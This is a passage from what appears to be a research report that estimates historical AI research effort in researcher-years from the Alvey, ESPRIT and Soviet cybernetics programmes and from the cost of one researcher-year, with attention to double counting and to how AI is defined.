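If IKBS, including architecture, had the same share of the people as of the money, about 300 of the 2,000 people worked on it. The only exact count is for a smaller group, the 36 "journeymen", mostly from firms, who by May 1987 had each spent six months at the Turing Institute or Imperial College learning to use AI on their employers' problems. Their time adds up to 18 person-years, part of which was training.

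### What Alvey added

Additionality is the extent to which a programme caused research that would not otherwise have been done. It does not matter for an estimate of AI research effort since 1956, which counts all the work that was done. The ten researchers in the invented firm count as ten whether Alvey made their work possible or only paid half the cost of work the firm would have done anyway.

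Adding Alvey's budget to a separate estimate of industrial AI research can count existing work twice. A team of ten whose existing work was relabelled as Alvey research, for example, would appear once in Alvey's matching funds and again in the firm's own research budget. The risk of double counting rises with the amount of work the firms relabelled. Several of the large firms also received money from the European programme ESPRIT.

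Evaluators from the universities of Manchester and Sussex studied Alvey while it was running. One of them recalls in Alliance Manchester Business School's *Creating an innovation ecosystem for AI* that the evaluation lasted from 1983 to 1990, although Ringrose dates their appointment to late 1984. Studying projects as they happen is better than asking about them years later, when people may have forgotten the failures. But it can't show what the same researchers would have done without Alvey.

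The evaluators' findings on AI suggest that Alvey led to work that would not have happened otherwise, at least in universities. Arnold, who evaluated the IKBS programme, concluded that it had strengthened the group of academic researchers and begun to build AI skills in industry. Ringrose agrees that the number of academics rose, but found that firms did little AI work and that university research moved no closer to practical use. Oakley had run the programme, so his admission in *Look Back in Alvey* that few new commercial products had succeeded is more persuasive than his claim that it produced a pool of highly skilled technologists and better links between universities and industry.

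None of these judgements includes an estimate of how much research Alvey added, and some AI research would have taken place without the programme. The research council had already designed its own AI programme in 1981, and Ringrose thinks the council might have gone ahead with it if the government had rejected Alvey. Some of Alvey's academic work would then have happened under a different name, probably with less money.

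By 1985 the IKBS programme had received 158 applications for research grants, of which it had approved 72 and rejected 80. Britain had very few AI scientists four years earlier, so some applicants must have been newly trained or have moved from neighbouring subjects. Others may have started to describe their existing research as AI because there was now money for it, which would not have added to AI research.

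According to one of Keliher's sources, some researchers, especially in image processing, came back to Britain from the United States. British AI gained from their return, but they might have done the same research if they had stayed. A scientist who moves from California to Britain adds nothing to a worldwide count of research effort, however much the British programme paid for the move.

### A low and a high estimate

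The estimates below start from the evaluation's table, which separates public money for firms from public money for universities. This makes it possible to add matching funds only where firms were supposed to pay them. The amount for speech and vision assumes that they accounted for 44% of the interface programme in this table too.

| Part of Alvey | Low estimate | High estimate | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
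| IKBS, public money | £20.0 million | £20.0 million | Official evaluation |
| IKBS, firms' contribution | None | £11.8 million | Assumed equal to firms' grants |
| Speech and vision | £11.4 million | £14.6 million | 1987 shares; matching in the high estimate only |
| Computer architecture | None | £17.8 million | Official evaluation; assumed matching |
| Half of the demonstrators | None | £17.2 million | Project descriptions; assumed matching |
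| IKBS infrastructure | None | £6.3 million | Programme director's 1986 figures |
| **Total** | **£31 million** | **£88 million** | |

The low estimate is too low because it excludes all matching funds, as if every firm had reported twice its real costs. Counting IKBS, speech and vision with their matching funds gives £46 million, and adding a share of the infrastructure brings the most likely figure to about £50 million. Most of the difference between that and £88 million comes from parallel computers and demonstrators, so the result depends more on the definition of AI than on how honestly firms reported their costs.

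These figures cover only Alvey. They leave out the research council's other AI grants and everything Britain spent on AI after the programme, so they understate Britain's total for 1960 to 2000.

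## One researcher, several funders: ESPRIT

Many of the firms and universities in Alvey also took part in the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology (ESPRIT), which the European Community launched in 1984 to help its computing industry compete with American and Japanese firms. Each project joined companies, universities or research institutes from at least two member states. An engineer at a British firm could therefore work on both an Alvey project and an ESPRIT project, while the firm listed the engineer's salary in its own research accounts. Anyone who adds the Alvey, ESPRIT and company figures together may count that engineer more than once.

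### What each phase cost

The Community kept its accounts in European Currency Units (ECU), whose value was based on a basket of its members' currencies. The euro replaced the ECU one for one in 1999.

The commonly quoted figure of 1.5 billion ECU for the first phase is correct as a planned total, half of which the Community was to pay. A British minister told Parliament in March 1984 that the programme would cost 1,500 million ECU over five years (Hansard, 1984). Days earlier, another minister had put the cost at about £850 million (Hansard, 1984), or about 57 pence per ECU. The European Parliament document *Report* (Veronesi, 1983) gives "around 1.5 m ECU", an obvious misprint.

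The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 11 April 1988 concerning the European strategic programme* (1988) shows that the usual figure for the second phase, 1,600 million ECU, covers only the Community's money. The Community's contribution more than doubled between the two phases, but comparing the headline figures would suggest that ESPRIT grew by only 7%.

| Phase | Years | Community contribution (millions of ECU) | Total cost (millions of ECU) |
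|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1984–1988 | 750 | 1,500 |
| II | 1987–1992 | 1,600 | about 3,000 |
| III | 1991–1994 | 1,338 | about 2,500 |
| IV | 1994–1998 | about 1,500 (assumed) | about 2,800 |

The total for the second phase is less than double the Community's contribution because nobody had to match the 102 million ECU for staff and administration or the 80 million for supporting activities such as spreading results. The totals for the last two phases assume the same ratio of total to contribution. The third phase's contribution comes from *RTD programme in the field of information technologies (1990-1994)*, a page on CORDIS, the Community's research information service. The figure for the fourth phase continues the third phase's yearly rate for four years.

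Ringrose describes ESPRIT as a ten-year programme costing 4.7 billion ECU. The first two phases add up to exactly that if one doubles the second phase's 1,600 million, so the figure probably includes the participants' share and leaves out the third phase. An analyst who took it for Community money would overstate public spending by a factor of two.

These are all plans or authorisations, not payments, and they leave out some of the research. Organisations in countries such as Sweden and Austria could join projects at their own expense, according to *ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology*, a summary prepared for an American audience. In the same summary, Patrick van Hove, an ESPRIT official, pointed out that DARPA paid the whole cost of its projects while the Community paid half. Comparing public budgets alone would therefore make European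 research look about half its real size.

### What became of AI

ESPRIT began with five areas: microelectronics, software technology, advanced information processing, office systems and computer-integrated manufacturing. AI was mainly in advanced information processing. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* describes this area as preparing industry for the move from data processing to "knowledge processing". Ringrose treats the area as the counterpart of Alvey's programme for intelligent knowledge-based systems. The ESPRIT area also paid for research on computer architectures.

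Project counts give a rough idea of the area's budget. The area had 51 of the 226 projects that Ringrose lists for the first phase, or 23%, slightly more than the fifth that an equal split would give. If it had the same share of the money, it received about 170 million ECU from the Community and cost about 340 million in total. These figures could be too high, because large industrial projects were due to receive three-quarters of ESPRIT's money and the area may have had more than its share of small academic ones.

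In the second phase the Council replaced the five areas with three sectors. One of them, information processing systems, had 475 million ECU and four parts:

- systems design
- knowledge engineering, which included machine learning and programs that reason from incomplete information
- advanced architectures, especially parallel computers
- signal processing, which included images and speech

The Council did not divide the 475 million ECU among these areas, and the sum also included part of the money for basic research and supporting activities. Subtracting that part and splitting the rest equally gives knowledge engineering about 107 million ECU. Basic research had about 65 million ECU for four named subjects, one of which was "Artificial intelligence and cognitive science". An equal share for that subject adds 16 million, which brings AI to about 123 million ECU, or 8% of the Community's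 contribution. Including signal processing raises the total to about 230 million, or 14%.

The apparent fall from 23% is partly due to the new headings. Advanced information processing had included both AI and computer architectures, but architectures now had their own heading. Some AI was also in the applications sector, which covered factory robots and systems that could interpret camera images.

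AI is even harder to find in the third phase. CORDIS's *ESPRIT invitation to tender* lists domains such as microelectronics, high-performance computing and home systems, with no obvious place for AI. The Commission of the European Communities' 1992 progress report, *Specific research and technological development programme in the field of information technology*, describes work on knowledge representation, computer vision and speech recognition under basic research, but puts low-cost vision sensors under manufacturing and a mobile robot under information processing.

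The name "advanced information processing" returned after a call for proposals in 1993, when CORDIS's *Summaries of ESPRIT projects software and advanced information processing* listed 92 projects and 17 exploratory actions in a sector that combined it with software. CORDIS's *Call for proposals for the ESPRIT programme* lists "software technologies" and "long-term research" among the domains of the fourth phase. Someone tracking "advanced information processing" through the accounts would see AI disappear in the late 1980s and return larger a few years later, but neither change is evidence of how many people worked on it.

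Even a complete list of projects would leave difficult cases. Three ESPRIT projects on speech, all running around 1990, are good examples:

- **SUNDIAL** built systems that could hold a conversation by telephone about train times, flights or hotels. It had to recognise continuous speech, work out what the caller wanted and manage the dialogue. Almost any definition of AI would include it.
- **SUNSTAR** added speech to office equipment and public telephone services. It mainly combined existing technology and did not address fundamental problems of recognition. Its researchers studied how to make such systems comfortable to use, which is closer to product design.
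- **SAM** developed tests and recordings for comparing speech systems in at least eight languages. Its staff did not have to build a better recogniser, but other researchers needed their work to measure progress.

An analyst could count one, two or all three. Counting all three is most consistent with the treatment of speech in the earlier programmes, although it adds a good deal of engineering. The same problem arises with vision. *EC research funding in robotics* lists four small projects on vision and inspection for automated manufacturing alongside four on robotic welding, and an analyst could determine how much of either group was AI only from the projects' technical reports.

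### Planned staff and actual people

Veronesi reports that before the first phase began, the Commission, the Community's executive, expected staffing to peak at 1,967 person-years a year. The Commission's own staff were to number only 91. At the end of the phase, The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work* reported that the agreement on new funding had secured the immediate future of 3,000 researchers on 200 projects.

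The two figures agree if the 3,000 researchers spent an average of about two-thirds of their time on ESPRIT. That is plausible, since the programme included professors and company engineers with other duties. Another possible explanation is that the projects became larger than planned.

| Staffing assumption for the first phase | Person-years | Cost per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| Rising in equal yearly steps to 1,967 | 5,900 | 254,000 ECU (£144,000) |
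| 1,967 in every year | 9,835 | 153,000 ECU (£86,000) |
| 3,000 full-time in every year | 15,000 | 100,000 ECU (£57,000) |

The first row is hard to believe, and even the last is well above the £33,000 a year that the same method gives for Alvey. Expensive equipment for making microchips could explain some of the difference. Spending on the first phase may also have continued after 1988, in which case the 1.5 billion ECU covered more than five years of work. If the Commission's plan counted only staff to be paid with Community money, the true number would be twice as high and the cost about 76,000 ECU, or £43,000. The third row is probably the most useful because it is based on people reported to be at work, but its figure is too low if many of them were part-time.

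### How one engineer becomes two

Suppose a firm employs ten engineers on research, each at a full cost of 100,000 ECU a year. Six work on a project in a national programme and four on an ESPRIT project. Each programme pays half the cost of its project and the firm pays the rest.

The national programme then records a project costing 600,000 ECU, and ESPRIT records one costing 400,000. The firm's research accounts include all ten engineers, at a total cost of 1 million ECU. An analyst's count of researcher-years depends on which of these figures they add together.

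| Figures added | Total | Implied researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Full project costs in both programmes | 1.0 million ECU | 10 |
| Both grants and the firm's full research spending | 1.5 million ECU | 15 |
| Full project costs and the firm's full research spending | 2.0 million ECU | 20 |
| Both grants and the firm's spending after subtracting them | 1.0 million ECU | 10 |

Taking part in two programmes causes no double counting in the first row, because each engineer's time appears in only one of them. Double counting usually comes from adding the firm's accounts to the programme budgets. For the largest companies, this would hardly change the total, because ESPRIT provided only about 2% of their research spending, according to the Commission's progress report. With equal matching, ESPRIT work was about 4% of their research. But an estimate that already includes these companies' full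 accounts should add nothing for their part of ESPRIT.

The programmes overlap only when a firm charges the same hours to both. If the firm also charges the full time of two of its ESPRIT engineers to the national project, the two programmes together record 1.2 million ECU and appear to have paid for 12 researcher-years. The firm recovers the entire cost of those two engineers, half from each funder.

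Headcounts are easier to get wrong than spending totals. An engineer who divides the week equally between two projects costs each 50,000 ECU, so the money adds up correctly, but each programme may count the engineer as one researcher. Adding Alvey's almost 2,000 participants to ESPRIT's 3,000 researchers could therefore count some people twice, even if nobody paid for the same hour twice.

Researchers can also be counted twice when universities lend them to a programme. Eurotra, a separate Community programme on machine translation, was supposed to have eight temporary staff, but the budget authorities approved no posts for 1983 and 1984. The Commission of the European Communities (1986) reported that it had arranged for university institutes to lend scientists full-time or part-time instead. These scientists would probably be included in counts of both university researchers and Eurotra's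 team.

### How far Alvey and ESPRIT overlapped

Ringrose lists the contracts that British organisations held in each programme. The table gives the largest industrial participants and some of the universities.

| Organisation | Alvey contracts | ESPRIT contracts |
|---|---|---|
| GEC | 66 | 45 |
| ICL and its associated firms STC and STL | 68 | 35 |
| Plessey | 39 | 15 |
| British Telecom | 31 | 14 |
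| London University colleges, except University College | 43 | 10 |
| University College London | 17 | 6 |
| Manchester University | 18 | 4 |
| Cambridge University | 29 | 2 |

Of the 141 ESPRIT contracts in Ringrose's list of British firms, 135 belonged to firms that also had Alvey contracts. The organisations therefore overlapped nearly completely, but the research overlapped much less. In microelectronics, where the two programmes covered much the same topics, Ringrose writes that British hardware firms worked in identical areas under both programmes "but not on identical projects".

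In AI, Alvey and ESPRIT partly replaced each other. The Alvey directorate encouraged British researchers to apply to ESPRIT for work that Alvey did not cover well, and tried to keep them in Alvey for the rest. British organisations took part in 34 of ESPRIT's 51 projects in advanced information processing, a lower proportion than in any other area except manufacturing. Their participation was high in computer architectures, which Alvey had neglected at first.

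A few projects moved from Alvey to ESPRIT. Roger Hird, who represented Britain on ESPRIT's management committee, told Ringrose that towards the end he and his colleagues put Alvey proposals directly into ESPRIT, and gave Flagship as an example. The ESPRIT work may have been a later stage of Alvey's Flagship project, in which case both budgets should be counted. If the stages overlapped, both budgets could include some of the same work.

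Britain contributed about 18% of the Community's budget in 1992, and member states expected to get a similar share back in contracts. If Britain had 18% of the work in advanced information processing, its part of the first phase cost about £35 million of the area's £190 million. Alvey most likely spent about £50 million on AI. If every hour of the British ESPRIT work also appeared in Alvey's accounts, the combined total of £240 million would be about 17% too high, which is a rough ceiling on the error. If one hour in five did, the total would be about 3% too high.

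A total for Britain alone is more vulnerable to double counting. If duplication were complete, £85 million of recorded research would represent only £50 million of work. Ringrose's finding about separate projects makes complete duplication very unlikely, and even that error would be smaller than the error from choosing a different definition of AI.

France and Germany also had large national computing programmes, and Ringrose thought duplication with ESPRIT was likely there too. Anyone who adds those budgets to ESPRIT's would have to repeat the exercise for each country.

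### The rules against paying twice

None of the 13 articles in the Council's decision on the second phase forbids participants from accepting national money for the same work. The closest provision requires each contractor to make "a significant contribution" and bear a substantial part of the costs. A firm that covered its half with a national grant would have contributed nothing, which seems contrary to the rule's purpose, but the decision does not mention this case. Individual contracts may have been stricter.

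For universities, the Community could instead pay up to 100% of *additional* costs, meaning the new expenses that a project created. In principle this prevented double payment, since a professor already on the university's payroll was not an additional cost. It also means that the Community's budget omits the professor's research time, as Alvey's did.

The Community relied mainly on governments to tell each other what they were funding. The decision required member states and the Commission to exchange information about related research, including research that neither of them ran. But they only had to share what they were free to disclose, and whoever supplied the information could ask for confidentiality. Ringrose found that civil servants who ran national programmes saw the Commission's wish to coordinate those programmes as a threat to their budgets and independence, so they had little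 reason to volunteer details. Veronesi had already asked in 1983 how ESPRIT would relate to national programmes, and considered the question extremely delicate.

### A low and a high estimate

The low estimate counts only Community money and defines AI narrowly. It assumes that half of advanced information processing in the first phase was AI, and for the second phase it counts knowledge engineering and the AI part of basic research. The high estimate counts all of advanced information processing in the first phase, adds signal processing in the second, and includes the participants' share of project costs. Both estimates apply the second phase's proportions to later spending.

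| Phase | Low estimate (millions of ECU) | High estimate (millions of ECU) | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 85 | 340 | Project counts; the planned total |
| II | 125 | 445 | The Council's budget; equal splits within it |
| III | 105 | 370 | Recorded contribution; second-phase shares |
| IV | 115 | 415 | None; earlier rates carried forward |
| **Total** | **430** | **1,570** | |

The low estimate leaves out about half of the research it is meant to measure, because it excludes the share that firms had to pay themselves. Adding that share while keeping the narrow definition gives a little over 800 million ECU, which is a better starting point for counting researchers.

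## When there is no usable budget: Soviet cybernetics

The ESPRIT estimates start from sums that the European Community published, but there seems to be no Soviet spending total for AI, or even for cybernetics, the much larger field that contained it. Lists of institutes, staff and papers do survive. The missing total matters less if an analyst counts people directly, because the count doesn't depend on what they cost. The AI share still has to be estimated, which is harder here than for any of the Western programmes.

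### What the word covered

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. Soviet philosophy journals attacked it as a bourgeois pseudoscience in the early 1950s, according to Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, a history based on the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Cybernetics became respectable again after Stalin's death, and by the early 1960s the term covered control engineering, machine translation, mathematical economics, brain research and much else.

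*From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (Gerovitch 2002) describes Soviet cybernetics as both a field of research and a movement to reform science and society. Reformers therefore had a reason to use the word "cybernetics" loosely, and so did people seeking promotion. After the Communist Party endorsed the field in 1961, "many career-minded scientists began using 'cybernetics' as a buzzword" (Gerovitch, quoted in *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*).

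A subject index from 1965 gives a rough idea of how little of Soviet cybernetics was AI. CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) lists 79 of the index's main headings, including queueing theory, relay circuits and mathematical genetics. Only three of the 79 (4%) are plainly AI: pattern recognition, the mathematical modelling of thought processes, and perceptrons (simple networks that learn to classify). However, nobody knows how many researchers worked under each heading.

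The Academy first used "AI" as an official label in 1973, when it set up a council under Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general. Pospelov's circle used the term unusually, to mean tools for managing systems too complex to describe completely, such as a seaport or a city. They classed Kaissa, a world champion chess program, as operations research because it didn't imitate the way people think about chess.

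They also kept their distance from pattern recognition and statistical learning. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose theory of statistical learning later became famous abroad, did not belong to the Academy's AI bodies. Neither did Mark Aizerman, who led a machine-learning group at the same Moscow institute. Yet the CIA (1964) included Aizerman in a list of Soviet AI researchers nine years before the first AI council. Whether he counts as an AI researcher depends on whose definition an analyst uses.

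### Moscow, Kyiv and Novosibirsk

The Academy created its Scientific Council on Cybernetics in 1959 and put Aksel Berg, a radio engineer and admiral, in charge. The council coordinated other people's research. It met every two weeks in 1965 and helped organise at least six large conferences around that time. It later gained the formal powers of an institute but no extra staff. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Ukraine* credits it with coordinating about 500 research groups by the mid-1960s. Kassel's *Soviet Cybernetics Research* (1971), a RAND study for ARPA, found that the Academy reported regularly on more than 60 institutes working wholly or partly on cybernetics.

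The best-known institute was in Kyiv. Viktor Glushkov first visited its predecessor in 1956, and in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* he recalls a small laboratory with four holders of the Soviet equivalent of a PhD and "hardly any young specialists". The laboratory became the Institute of Cybernetics in 1962, and CIA analysts later thought that Glushkov might succeed Berg as "cybernetics czar". His most ambitious plan was a national computer network for managing the Soviet economy, the subject of Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). The government never built the network as he had designed it.

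The Soviet government did pay for smaller systems to manage factories and ministries. *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 3, No. 1* (Holland, 1973), part of a RAND series on Soviet computing, reports that these typically took 250 person-years each to develop. *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 1, No. 2* (Holland, 1971) reports that about 30 systems for whole industries or economic sectors were under way in 1971. At 250 person-years each, they would have taken about 7,500 person-years. Almost none of this work was AI under the usual definitions, and including it in an AI total would outweigh everything else.

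The groups that called their work AI were much smaller. Dmitry Pospelov, who shared a surname with the general, ran a laboratory at the Academy's main computer centre in Moscow. The Academy's Siberian computer centre in Novosibirsk opened an AI laboratory in 1977. Andrei Ershov and Aleksandr Narinyani coordinated work there on machine translation and a formal model of Russian.

### What a rouble budget would leave out

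Even complete accounts for these institutes would not reveal what they spent on AI. The state gave an academy institute a lump sum, based largely on its approved posts, and the director divided it up. The accounts would list wages, buildings and equipment, but would not separate a pattern-recognition group's spending from that of other groups.

Some of the work was also secret. The CIA's 1966 report mentions classified research on pattern recognition under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy. A Soviet scientist described this research as "not in the plan". Kassel noticed that one large Moscow institute passed much of its research on to industry, but that the published record of applications was patchy. He suspected that many of the unpublished applications were military.

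American intelligence did not provide a usable figure. The CIA's 1964 report calls government support for AI "substantial", which is too vague to indicate a budget. Any Soviet figures would need checking, since Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* describes bureaucrats who forged or exaggerated data to please their superiors.

Converting roubles to dollars would add further error. Suppose an institute spent 5 million roubles in a year and each researcher cost 5,000 roubles, including overheads. The institute paid for 1,000 researcher-years. In the late 1980s the official rate was roughly 0.63 roubles to the dollar, which makes the budget about $8 million. At an American cost of $150,000 per researcher-year, that would pay for only 53 researcher-years, about a twentieth of the true number. In November 1989 the Soviet government introduced a tourist rate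 of 6.26 roubles to the dollar, at which the same budget would pay for 5, about one two-hundredth of the true number. The institute and its costs are invented, but the exchange rates are real.

Dividing roubles by a rouble cost avoids this, as dividing yen by a yen cost did for Japan, but it still doesn't handle equipment well. A million roubles could pay 400 people 200 roubles a month for a year, but it could not buy an American computer unless the institute also had foreign currency and an export licence. In the 1960s and even the 1970s, some engineers had to assemble a computer themselves before they could use one, according to DataArt, a software company that runs a website about Glushkov. Holland (1967), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, reports that computers' input and output devices broke down nearly every day.

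A laboratory in that position uses its researchers' time where an American laboratory would spend money, so a count of its staff overstates the time they spend on research.

### What can be counted instead

Staff numbers are the most direct substitute for a budget, but they depend on which units count as part of an institute. Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Institute of Cybernetics of the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine* puts the staff of Glushkov's institute at more than 2,000 in the mid-1980s. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso puts it at 6,500 when the Soviet Union collapsed. The larger figure probably includes the design offices and plant attached to the institute, though neither source explains the difference.

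The number of institutes is a worse guide. The CIA reported that six new ones roughly doubled the total in 1965. But the institutes in Yerevan and Baku were reorganised computer centres, and the one in Leningrad studied social questions. An analyst who assumed that the workforce had also doubled would be counting many existing staff as new when only the name of their workplace had changed.

The CIA based its 1964 list of roughly 90 Soviet researchers on published names, so it omits people who did secret work and published nothing. Some of those listed hardly qualify as researchers, including a student, several editors and a contributor to the party journal *Kommunist*. Glushkov appears three times, under a computing centre, a council and an institute.

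Kassel used authorship more systematically, because he knew of no staff table for the Moscow institute he studied. He grouped people who had written papers together and treated each group as a team. This method can show how an institute divided its effort. In 1968, for example, 10% of the institute's authors wrote about control devices driven by air or liquid. It is a weaker guide to when people were working, because Kassel had to date their careers by their publications, and some went several years without publishing.

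AI councils and associations identify people who accepted the AI label. In the Academy's archives, Kirtchik found estimates of 30 to 35 specialists capable of leading AI projects in 1975 and 250 people engaged in the field in 1986. The first figure counts only leaders and the second counts everyone, so the roughly eightfold difference between them does not measure growth. If each leader in 1975 had four colleagues, the field already had about 160 people, and it grew by closer to 50% over the eleven years.

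The figure of 250 comes from Germogen Pospelov, who was trying to persuade the Academy to create a stronger AI council. He had a reason to make the field look small, especially next to the several thousand people he thought worked on AI in the United States. His definition of AI also left out many of the people on the CIA's list, more than half of whom worked on recognition, reading machines or machines that learned.

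**Conference attendance** is a better measure of interest than of research work. About 1,000 people attended a 1962 conference in Moscow on the philosophy of cybernetics, more than ten times the number of researchers the CIA could name two years later. Six of the ten reports at the conference were closely related to AI. In 1975, 220 foreign scientists attended the main international AI conference in Tbilisi, so attendance there reflects détente as well as the size of Soviet AI.

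Publications are easier to compare, because each one required at least some work. A 1965 symposium on pattern recognition had more than 60 papers. Another on cybernetics that year had about 130, with AI and heuristics as one of four topics, so an equal split would give that topic about 32. But a paper could represent a month's work or several years', and the same researcher could present at both symposia. RAND's earlier series on Soviet computing would not resolve these uncertainties, because it was meant to report publications and activities rather than the details of research projects.

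### From 2,000 staff to AI researchers

Glushkov's institute has the best staff figures, so it is a reasonable place to try an estimate. The estimate requires knowing what proportion of the staff were researchers and what proportion of those researchers worked on AI.

Neither is on record for the 1980s, but later figures suggest a range for the first, the share of staff who did research. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's entry, updated in 2022, lists 400 scientists among about 700 staff, or 57%. The Ukrainian-language entry *Кібернетики Інститут ім. В. Глушкова НАНУ* (2013), in Енциклопедія Сучасної України, lists 226 people with advanced research degrees among just over 700 staff, or about 32%. The 32% figure is probably too low, because people can do research without such a degree.

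The low estimate of the AI share is 4%, which was AI's share of headings in the 1965 index. The high estimate is 13%, because 3 of the institute's 23 departments in 2013 had "intelligent" in their names. Both are proxies from the wrong decade, but AI is unlikely to have been much more than 13% of an institute known mainly for computers and control systems.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
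| Staff, mid-1980s | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who were researchers | 32% | 57% |
| Share of researchers working on AI | 4% | 13% |
| **AI researchers** | **about 25** | **about 150** |

If the staff and these shares held steady, the institute did between 250 and 1,500 researcher-years of AI work in a decade. Uncertainty about the AI share contributes more to that sixfold range than uncertainty about the proportion of researchers.

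Pospelov's figure of 250 AI researchers nationwide provides a check on these estimates. The low estimate would put a tenth of them in Kyiv. The high one would put 60% there, which seems too high given that Moscow and Novosibirsk also had AI laboratories. Applying the high shares to 6,500 staff would give about 480 AI researchers in Kyiv alone, nearly twice Pospelov's national total. Either most of those 6,500 people did other kinds of work or Pospelov's definition was extremely narrow, and the first explanation is simpler.

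### The answer to Japan, and the collapse

Japan's Fifth Generation project drew more official attention to AI in the Soviet Union, as it had in Britain. According to Krayneva, the Soviet Union created START in 1985, a temporary team meant to develop fifth-generation computers in response to the "Japanese challenge". The team was a new way of organising research, and it contributed to the founding of an informatics institute in Novosibirsk. If START's members kept their posts at other institutes, adding the team to those institutes' staff would count them twice. Much of START's work was computer design, so it also raises the same problem as the parallel computers in Alvey and Strategic Computing.

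The Kyiv institute was also working on parallel computing, and its EC-1766 supercomputer went into production in 1987. That year the Academy gave AI high priority and moved it from the cybernetics council to a council of its own, closer to the officials responsible for computing. A count of AI bodies would show a burst of activity between 1987 and 1989, when the Soviet Association for AI was also founded, but many of the people in these new bodies had belonged to the earlier AI sections.

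Better organisation could not make up for poor equipment. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) blamed part of the Soviet lag in computing on weak incentives and poor coordination between design institutes and factories. Computer designers also duplicated one another's work because they didn't know about it.

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, inflation made budgets almost useless as a measure of research. Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold in 1992, so a science budget that doubled in roubles that year would have lost more than nine-tenths of its purchasing power. Yet researchers could stay on the staff list while earning most of their income elsewhere.

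The Kyiv institute's staff fell by roughly two-thirds, from more than 2,000 to about 700. Measured from 6,500, the fall is nearly 90%, but some of those people may have changed employer only on paper. In 1993 the institute became part of a larger Cybernetics Centre, alongside separate institutes for computing machines and for software, two subjects in which it had previously had its own design offices. Other researchers left the country. Vapnik, for instance, moved to Bell Laboratories in the United States around 1990, so his later work belongs in an American count.

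### A national range

The low estimate below assumes that the people on the CIA's list and in Pospelov's count spent half their time on AI, and the high estimate assumes they worked on it full-time. The high estimate also doubles the CIA's figure to allow for people the agency missed, and triples Pospelov's to include the pattern recognition and learning research he left out. Both estimates interpolate between the two counts and reduce the number of researchers by 65% after 1991, in line with the smaller fall in Kyiv.

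| Period | Low estimate (researcher-years) | High estimate (researcher-years) | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1972 | 600 | 2,300 | The CIA's list of names |
| 1973–1985 | 1,100 | 6,000 | Interpolation |
| 1986–1991 | 750 | 4,500 | Pospelov's 1986 estimate |
| 1992–2000 | 400 | 2,400 | The later fall in Kyiv's staff |
| **Total** | **2,850** | **15,200** | |

The doubling and tripling are guesses, and the last row is the weakest because it applies one institute's decline to several countries. But even the low total is about as large as the upper part of the range for Japan's whole Fifth Generation project. An estimate of world effort based only on published budgets would count this work as zero.

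### Whether obscure work should count

Soviet researcher-years should arguably count for less than years at Stanford in an estimate of how quickly shared knowledge of AI grew. Hardly anyone outside the country read the work, so few researchers abroad could build on it. People working with unreliable computers also probably tested fewer ideas in a year.

Davidson's kind of forecast instead uses past effort to judge how hard AGI is to build, so an unsuccessful attempt is evidence of difficulty even if American researchers never heard about it. Unfamiliar work may even be more informative if it tried something different. Dmitry Pospelov and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin rejected the idea, central to Newell and Simon's programs, that solving a problem means choosing a path through a maze of given options. They wanted a machine to build its own model of the situation first. Their failure to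 produce general intelligence provides some evidence about that approach, which another copy of an American program would not have provided.

Soviet researchers were also less isolated than they might seem. The CIA's 1966 report cites an American review of switching theory, the mathematics behind logic circuits, which found that Soviet authors knew foreign work well and seldom repeated it. Soviet ideas took longer to spread abroad, but they could still matter a great deal when they arrived, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory did.

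Giving Soviet work equal weight seems right when counting research effort. An analyst measuring shared knowledge could reasonably discount obscure work, but should then also discount classified American research and unpublished work at Japanese firms.

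## What one researcher-year cost

The Soviet estimates were based on numbers of people, so they didn't require a cost per researcher-year. The other programmes' records give amounts of money, and converting these to researcher-years requires the full cost of a researcher-year in the right decade and for the right kind of employer. Dividing one programme's budget by its own headcount is a poor way to find that cost. For Japan's ICOT, whose headcount left out the firms' engineers, it gives more than ¥50 million. A survey of many employers is safer, and in one such survey the average American industrial researcher cost about $130,000 in 1985. University AI groups, which relied on graduate students, probably cost closer to $80,000 per researcher-year, but that figure is less certain.

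### What the money pays for

A researcher's salary is often less than half the full cost of a researcher-year. The budget below breaks down that cost for a staff researcher and a graduate student at an American university in 1985. The amounts are invented, but they roughly fit Romer (2001), *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, which reports that salaries of all kinds make up most research spending and that equipment accounts for 5% to 7% of it at universities.

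| Item | Staff researcher | Graduate student |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or stipend | $45,000 | $11,000 |
| Benefits or tuition | $11,000 | $6,000 |
| Share of secretaries, technicians and programmers | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Travel and supplies | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Overheads (buildings and administration), at half of the above | $36,500 | $11,500 |
| Equipment | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| **Full cost** | **$116,500** | **$41,500** |

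The cost of a student's research depends on how much of the student's time counts as research. Grants usually pay students for half-time work, and students spend the rest of their time on courses and a thesis. If only the paid half counts, a full researcher-year costs $83,000. But the thesis is often the same research that the grant pays for, and if thesis time also counts, the cost could be close to $41,500.

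On these figures, a group of one staff researcher and two students costs $199,500 a year. The cost per researcher-year is about $100,000 if each student counts as half a researcher, $80,000 if each counts as three-quarters, and $67,000 if each counts as a whole one.

Stanford's AI laboratory looks much cheaper. In 1973 it had about $15,000 for each member who received ARPA support. Adjusted for the growth in graduates' pay, that is about $35,000 in 1985, less than the full cost of one student. This is another sign that many of those members had other income.

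### Firms and defence contractors

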